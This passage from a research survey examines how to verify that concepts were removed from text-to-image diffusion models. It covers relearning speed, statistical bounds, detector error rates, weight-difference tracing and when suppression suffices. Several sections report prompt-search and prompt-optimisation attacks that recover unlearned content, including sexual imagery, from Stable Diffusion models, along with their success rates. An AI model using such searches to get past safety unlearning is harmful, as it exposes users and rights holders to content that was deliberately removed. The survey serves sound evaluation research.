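$$S=1-\frac{n_{\text{unlearned}}}{n_{\text{reference}}}=1-\frac{55}{163}\approx0.66 .$$

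A saving near zero would mean the unlearned model learns horses as if for the first time. The same comparison works if we count example pictures instead of updates.

A damaged model may learn everything slowly, which would hide any saving in relearning the concept. Researchers can check this by teaching an invented creature to both the unlearned model and the reference model. If the unlearned model needs 200 updates to learn the creature and the reference model needs 160, the unlearned model is a slower learner in general. It learns horses about 3.0 times as fast as the reference model, and correcting for its slower learning raises this to about 3.7.

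Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure relearning speed without such a reference. Their score adds up how far the model's error stays above its final level during relearning, so a high score means slow relearning. For gradient descent on a convex loss $\mathcal L$, they prove that

$$\text{delay}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\bigl(\mathcal L(\theta)-\mathcal L^*\bigr),$$

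where $\mathcal L^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at the unlearned weights. The difference in brackets measures how badly the model does at the start. The ratio of curvatures measures how hard it is to train, and a method can raise it without removing any knowledge. Tran and Woo's own method tries to do this by mixing random noise into the weights.

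Tran and Woo's method slowed relearning on image classifiers. On Stable Diffusion, where the models relearned nudity, every version with their additions relearned faster than the plain method it was built on. They attribute the reversal to the different optimiser they had to use. All eight models scored between 506.5 and 538.0, but without a reference model we cannot tell whether any of these scores is high or low.

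### Has anyone run the comparison?

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest experiment on Stable Diffusion in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*. They fine-tuned the model to draw two people, unlearned one of them, and counted the training updates needed before a face-matching score passed 0.70 again. A reference model retrained without that person needed about 65 updates. The unlearned model needed 20 after SalUn, 45 after Meta-Unlearning and 75 after the paper's own method, with a spread of 5 to 10.

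By the formula above, the saving was 0.69 for SalUn and 0.31 for Meta-Unlearning, so both models had probably kept something. The difference between 75 and 65 is within the spread. The experiment covers only one likeness, which may have been easy to remove because the model had learned it in a short session. The reference may not have been blank either, because the photographs came from a celebrity dataset and Stable Diffusion could already have been trained on images of the same people.

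The UNO study also compared unlearned generators with retrained ones, on digits and faces. No known study has measured relearning against a reference model for an object, style or character that a text-to-image model learned in its main training.

Xiao and colleagues' work on classifiers suggests a version of this test that needs no second model. They measured how fast a network that had unlearned one class learned that class again, and how fast it learned five classes it had never seen. On a set of 20 broad classes, speed alone identified the unlearned class with 95.5% accuracy after unlearning with random labels. For a network retrained without the class, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. Researchers could compare how fast an image model relearns horses with how fast it learns several unfamiliar animals, though some animals are harder to learn than others.

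Even a large saving would not show which link had survived, since the model might have kept separate horse features but lost the link between them. A better test of the feature link would use examples that leave out part of the concept. Researchers could teach both models a new word from pictures of horses' heads and necks, then ask for the whole animal. Horses have long-haired tails, while donkeys and zebras have tufted ones. Neither model could learn about tails from these pictures, so if the unlearned model drew long-haired tails more often than the reference model, it would be completing the horse from what it had learned before unlearning.

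## What a positive or negative result can prove

If a concept such as "horse" has been removed from a model, no prompt, starting noise or setting will make the model draw it. A single picture of a horse therefore disproves removal. Pictures without a horse can't prove removal, however many there are, because they only put an upper bound on how often horses appear under the conditions sampled.

### When a detector finds nothing

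If a model draws the concept with probability $p$ in each image, the chance of getting $n$ independent images without it is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with no detections, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

In SAE-Audit's test on new scenes, a detector found no cats in 48 images from the model that had unlearned cats with UCE. Cats could still appear in up to 6.1% of such images. People did recognise a cat in one of 20 other images from that model.

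The formula also assumes that the images are independent, which they often aren't. To test an unlearned style, *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* generates 40 images, using five starting noises for each of eight objects. To test an unlearned object, it generates 60, using five noises for each of 12 styles. If the images were independent and none contained a detection, the limit would be 7.2% for 40 images and 4.9% for 60. But if the five images from each prompt always succeed or fail together, there are only eight or 12 independent observations, and the limits rise to 31% and 22%.

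These limits apply only to the kind of prompt sampled. A thousand images from prompts that name horses put no limit on how often feature prompts produce horses. A deliberate search can also find prompts that a random sample would almost never include. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) reports three kinds of prompt search on models that had unlearned sexual content. With 100 queries, the success rate was 0% for all three unlearning methods. With 10,000 queries, it was 8% for ESD, 60% for TraSCE and 65% for UCE, and it was still rising.

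A search's success rate can rise sharply with the number of queries even when each query has a very small chance of working. If that chance is about one in 10,000, a search with 100 queries succeeds about 1% of the time, and a search with 10,000 queries succeeds about 63% of the time.

Mansi and colleagues propose supplementing these success rates with an upper bound. They move the embeddings of prompts about a concept along a direction associated with it, generate images from the results and add up everything that could hide a failure:

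$$\text{bound}=\hat p_{\text{search}}+\hat p_{\text{image}}+\hat e_1+\hat e_2+\text{sampling margins}.$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{search}}$ is the share of moved embeddings that no longer seem to express the concept, which the method conservatively counts as failures. $\hat p_{\text{image}}$ is the share of images with a detection, and $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$ are the error rates of the text and image classifiers. A margin of 1.5 points on the image measurements requires about 12,270 images per concept.

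A model that had unlearned nothing had a bound of $26.8+15.8+13.4+13.7+4.0=73.7\%$ for depictions of violence. Detections contributed only 15.8 points, so a high bound is weak evidence that a concept leaks. For ten artistic styles on SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, the average bound ranged from 5.1% for UCE to 63.7% for ESD.

The guarantee covers only the average over a chosen distribution of embeddings, so prompts outside that distribution can exceed the bound. For styles unlearned with MACE on SD-Turbo, one of the prompt searches succeeded in 50.2% of cases, although the bound was 42.7%. The images also come from only 600 prompts per concept, and if all images from one prompt behaved alike, the margin would grow from 1.5 points to about 6.8.

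### Where a recovered concept comes from

A positive result shows that the model can produce the concept under the test conditions, but not where the visual information came from. The model may have retained it, or the test may have supplied it. Even an untrained network can reconstruct a picture it is given, and an added direction may carry part of the concept. A model that can generate horses and stripes may also be able to combine them into a zebra.

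The *SoK* survey by Ren and colleagues describes attacks on language models that optimise the numbers representing a prompt until the model gives a chosen answer. It cites a study in which such attacks made models produce information they had never seen. The attacks used the right answer as their target, so the optimised prompt itself could supply that information.

The value of a positive result therefore depends on how often the test succeeds on a model that never learned the concept. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

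$$\frac{P(\text{retained}\mid +)}{P(\text{not retained}\mid +)}=\frac{P(\text{retained})}{P(\text{not retained})}\times\frac{P(+\mid\text{retained})}{P(+\mid\text{not retained})} .$$

Suppose a test succeeds on 90% of models that retained the concept. If it also succeeds on 60% of models that never learned the concept, a positive result multiplies the odds of retention by only 1.5, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.25. If it succeeds on 3% of the models that never learned it, those factors are 30 and about 0.10. Few published tests include an estimate of this false-positive rate.

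### Errors in the scoring

Before any of this reasoning can start, a detector has to decide which images show the concept. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested common detectors on three kinds of pictures: the detector's usual kind of data, images from Stable Diffusion's training set, and images that Stable Diffusion had generated. The table gives recall, the share of pictures of the concept that the detector finds:

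| Detector and concept | Usual data (%) | Training images (%) | Generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, parachute | 98.0 | 83.5 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-50, church | 74.0 | 56.2 | 75.8 |
| CLIP, parachute or bird | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| CLIP, church or bird | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| CLIP, with or without Van Gogh's style | 60.1 | 67.0 | 78.8 |
| NudeNet, nudity | 49.9 | 51.1 | 56.9 |
| Q16, nudity | 38.7 | 23.3 | 5.8 |

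ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, almost never detected a parachute or church that wasn't there, but it missed about a quarter to a third of those in generated images. Some of these misses may be images where Stable Diffusion failed to draw the requested object. If they are real misses, though, finding nothing in 48 images with 70.2% recall is consistent with a true rate as high as 8.6%, not 6.1%.

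CLIP did very well on objects because the choice was easy. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses the same kind of rule, counting an image as showing the concept if CLIP places it closer to a description of the concept than to an unrelated description. If the options are "horse" and "bird", a donkey would probably count as a horse. Using "horse" and "donkey" as the options would test unlearning much better.

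Raw CLIP scores are less useful for judging single images. Liu and colleagues compared images from prompts with and without Van Gogh's name, and the scores overlapped substantially, so there is no score above which an image clearly shows his style. Averages over many images can still differ reliably.

To improve detection, Liu and colleagues trained a new classifier on all three kinds of pictures. Its accuracy on generated images was 98.8% for Van Gogh's style, 99.1% for churches and 97.8% for parachutes. However, these images came from the original model, whereas unlearned models also produce fragments such as loose fur and repeated bicycle frames. A classifier that is excellent on whole objects can still count these fragments as successful recoveries. Texture misleads style classifiers in a similar way. For example, adding the label "a pointillist painting" eliminated most of the apparent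 recoveries of Seurat.

Vision-language models can compare an image with examples instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) show a vision-language model three images from the original generative model and ask whether a fourth image contains the same concept. They tested two vision-language models, InternVL and Qwen, on styles and cartoon characters. InternVL recognised 82.5% of the styles and 83.2% of the characters, with false-positive rates of 4.7% and 1.5%. Qwen recognised 76.1% and 85.1%, with false-positive rates of 9.9% and 0.5%.

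The averages hide large disagreements between the judges on individual styles. Qwen recognised 57.5% of expressionist pictures, while InternVL recognised 92.2%. For pictures in the style of ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock prints, Qwen recognised 95.5% and InternVL 72.8%. Switching judges could therefore reverse which of these two styles appears harder to unlearn.

If a judge's recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ are known, they can be used to correct an observed rate $o$:

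$$p=\frac{o-f}{r-f} .$$

In the benchmark, InternVL found the unlearned artist's style in 9.8% of images after ESD and 3.8% after Receler. Correcting for classification errors lowers ESD's rate to 6.6%. Receler's rate is below the average false-positive rate, so it is compatible with no recovery. The corrected figures are rough because Moon and colleagues measured the errors on broad movements such as expressionism rather than on the benchmark's individual artists. They also acknowledge that scores from large models may be wrong in absolute terms, but expect them to reflect real differences between methods.

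InternVL detected the requested style in only 63.8% of the original model's images and the requested character in 68.3%, so a rate of 30% after unlearning is nearly half the original rate.

False positives matter most when a test keeps the best of several images. At a false-positive rate of 4.7%, a judge has a 69% chance of wrongly finding the style in at least one of 24 images. At 1.5%, the chance is 30%. In a search with 10,000 queries, even a rate of one in 10,000 images gives a 63% chance of apparent success. Part of the rise that Mansi and colleagues observed could therefore come from the detector, and running the same search on a reference model would show how much.

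Results for different concepts may not be comparable if they are scored with different thresholds. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts an artist's style as present if it is among the classifier's top ten predictions, but counts a church only if it is the top prediction. A classifier that ranked 100 artists at random would put each artist in the top ten 10% of the time. A higher recovery rate for styles than for objects could therefore result from the looser rule alone.

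Researchers can also make an intervention look successful by choosing its settings after seeing the results. If 20 ineffective variants each have an independent 5% chance of passing a significance test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the settings first and then testing them on newly generated images.

Some recent work tries to make scoring more consistent. *TILDE* (2026) considers a classifier unreliable by itself and combines a vision-language judge with CLIP scores for the rest of the prompt. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, put twelve unlearning methods and nine measures into one software library. This makes results easier to compare, but studies that use the same detector will all have its errors.

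### The missing reference model

Measuring the false-positive rate of a whole test, not just its detector, requires a model that never learned the concept. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) defines such a model for Grumpy Cat as one trained on the LAION-5B image collection minus every picture that contains the cat. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 A100 GPU-hours, according to the *Opt-In Art* paper by Ren and colleagues. Training a separate reference model for each of the thirteen concepts in a typical audit would take nearly two million GPU-hours.

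Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to decide which pictures to delete. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, use Spiderman as an example. Deleting the copyrighted images would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, red and blue, or the human form would remove far more than Spiderman. Liu and colleagues likewise say it is extremely difficult to determine which features are unique to a target.

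A narrow deletion can leave a model able to generate the concept. CommonCanvas was trained on openly licensed pictures, and its only training images of Mickey Mouse come from personal photographs, such as pictures of merchandise or costumes. Bogen and colleagues report that it can still generate the character.

Training a model "without horses" can mean removing pictures captioned "horse" or removing every picture with a visible horse, so evaluators can train a reference model for each definition. If a test recovers horses from the unlearned model more often than from both references, the unlearned model has probably retained something under either definition. If the recovery rate falls between those of the two references, whether the model has retained anything depends on the definition.

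Cheaper substitutes each answer part of the question:

| Substitute | What it helps to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | whether a test needs any learned knowledge | it can't draw anything |
| Model trained only on photographs | how easily a test produces an artist's style | it differs from Stable Diffusion in other ways |
| Small model trained without one class | whether a test works in principle | it has few other concepts to combine |
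| Original model, before it learns an invented creature | how much a test supplies by itself | a briefly learned concept may be easier to remove |

If a test recovers Van Gogh's style from an unlearned Stable Diffusion but not from the photograph-only model in *Opt-In Art*, the cause could be Stable Diffusion's retained knowledge of his paintings, its knowledge of other art, or its greater general ability. The photograph-only model was trained in 11,432 processor hours, about a thirteenth of the compute used for Stable Diffusion 1.4. It also uses a different text encoder and produces less realistic images on a standard test set. Its training data still included some art. Of 10,000 training pictures that the researchers inspected after filtering, about 0.7% contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations.

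### Traces of the edit

Researchers can sometimes identify the unlearned concept without generating any images. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced TRACER, which compares an unlearned model's weights with the original's and searches a list of words for those that best explain the difference.

The simplified version of UCE described earlier shows why this is possible. It redirects a name with embedding $c$ to a substitute $c^*$ by changing a matrix from $W$ to $W'$. Multiplying the change, $\Delta W=W'-W$, by its own transpose gives

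$$\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W=\frac{\|W(c^*-c)\|^2}{(\|c\|^2+\lambda)^2}\;c\,c^{\top}.$$

Everything before $c\,c^{\top}$ is a single number, so the change contains the direction of the name's embedding. Someone with both sets of weights can compare that direction with the embeddings of "horse", "church" and every other word on a list.

TRACER generalises this to other methods and to several concepts at once. It combines such products from all the changed layers into a matrix $G$. For a set of candidate words $S$, it then measures what share of the change they explain:

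$$\phi(S)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)} ,$$

where $P_S$ projects onto the space spanned by the words' representations. The method adds words one at a time and usually stops where the best remaining candidate no longer stands out clearly.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with twelve unlearning methods, TRACER always identified the unlearned object when there was only one. When ESD had removed five objects, TRACER found exactly the right set for 94% of the models. In a separate comparison with a list of 1,000 names, it found all the objects that ESD had unlearned. Comparing images from before and after unlearning found 82% of the unlearned objects when ESD had removed one and 16.2% when it had removed five.

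TRACER provides strong evidence about what the developers edited, but not about what the model retains. It needs the original weights, and much of what it detects is the change itself. If a developer used UCE on "horse" and then destroyed everything the other layers had learned about horses, UCE's change would still show which word was edited. A filter that deletes "horse" from prompts, however, leaves no trace in the weights, even though the model retains everything it learned about horses.

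Another kind of trace comes closer to showing retained knowledge. The *SoK* survey describes language models that had learned facts about invented people and then unlearned some of them. Their activations for the forgotten facts were far from those for similar facts they had never seen. A model that had never learned the forgotten facts should have similar activations for both sets. But unlearning itself trains the model on the forgotten facts, so it may have taught the model to recognise them as something to avoid.

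### When suppression is enough

Suppression is easiest to justify in a hosted service. Users can send prompts but can't alter the sampler, insert activations or retrain the model, and the operator can add filters and fix failures. Ren and colleagues argue in the *SoK* survey that suppression may be enough in such settings if the model no longer reproduces the target under expected use, and that developers may prefer it to removal.

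Expected use includes everything the service offers. If users can upload a picture and have the model fill in part of it, the operator needs to test masked pictures as well as prompts. The number of requests also matters, because detecting no instance of the concept in 10,000 independent images is still consistent with a rate of 0.03%. At that rate, a million similar requests could produce 300 pictures of the concept.

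Removing a concept from the whole service may not be possible. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him, so the system retains information about the character even if the image generator does not.

The law may require something different. Bogen and colleagues argue that suppression would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required removing training data. But removing the data would not guarantee lawful outputs, since a model might still produce something close to a protected character using what it learned from other data. Under copyright law, the question is whether two works are substantially similar in their expression, and neither a formula nor a detector rate can settle that.

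Suppression protects much less once developers release the weights. Anyone can then change the sampler, learn an embedding for a new word or fine-tune the model, and someone with the original weights may work out what to look for. The original Stable Diffusion is also public, so unlearning a concept in a new copy doesn't make the concept unavailable.

Ren and colleagues conclude in *Opt-In Art* that restricting training data may not be enough to protect a style, because their photograph-only model learned styles from so few paintings. Once weights are released, removing a concept helps in practice only to the extent that teaching it from scratch takes more effort than restoring it. That difference may be small for styles and could be larger for objects and characters with a complicated structure, but measuring it would require the reference models that researchers mostly lack.
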